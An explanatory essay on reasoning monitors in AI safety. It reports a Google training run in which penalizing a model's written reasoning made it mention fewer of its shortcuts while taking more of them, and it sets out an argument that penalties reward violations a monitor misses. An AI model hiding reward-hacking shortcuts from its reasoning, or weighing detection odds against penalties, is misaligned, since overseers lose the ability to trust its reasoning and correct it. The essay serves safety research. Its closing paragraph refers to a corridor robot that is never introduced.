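Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives overseers another view of what they do. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this reasoning a boon for safety researchers, but the main limitation is that it doesn't always show what the model is thinking. In October 2026, Google described what can happen when training penalizes the reasoning.

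*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If that means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This is a rough calculation, because the measures may not count the same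 things, but it shows how the fall in wording could mislead someone who read only the reasoning into thinking the model was improving.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since the quoted passage doesn't include the number taken in the comparison run. The affected run was also small and wasn't part of any model Google released.

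Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why penalties can have this effect. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent $g$ points, and a monitor notices with probability $p$ and deducts $f$ points. Breaking the rule pays on average if

$$g > p \times f$$

If an agent gains 3 points by breaking a rule and loses 10 when caught, a monitor that catches 40% of violations makes the expected penalty 4 points, so breaking the rule lowers the agent's expected score. If the monitor catches only 20%, the expected penalty is 2 points, and breaking the rule raises the expected score. Training can therefore raise the score either by reducing violations or by making them harder to notice, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive, so more training can make an agent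 less safe.

Google responds by not penalizing written reasoning. Overseers can still read it, but training doesn't reward the model for making it look better. This keeps the reasoning more informative, but it also means Google can't train directly against bad behavior that shows up there. The reasoning is still incomplete, since the model already didn't mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start. Baum also argues that rewarding results alone can favor motivated reasoning, in which an agent talks itself into breaking a rule.

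Evidence about a model's behavior can also influence training indirectly. If a developer discards every version whose reasoning looks bad and keeps the first one whose reasoning looks clean, this selection favors models that don't mention their shortcuts. Developers put less pressure on what the model writes if they read its reasoning to find the cause of a problem, then fix the task or the reward.

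The decision to leave evidence out of training should depend on how easily the agent can change that evidence without changing its behavior. The corridor robot can't easily set off its bump sensor less often without hitting fewer things, so the supplier has good reason to train on the sensor's records. The robot can more easily make its delivery reports look better without improving the deliveries. The building manager would learn more from these reports if the supplier never used them as a reward and she sometimes checked them against the camera footage.
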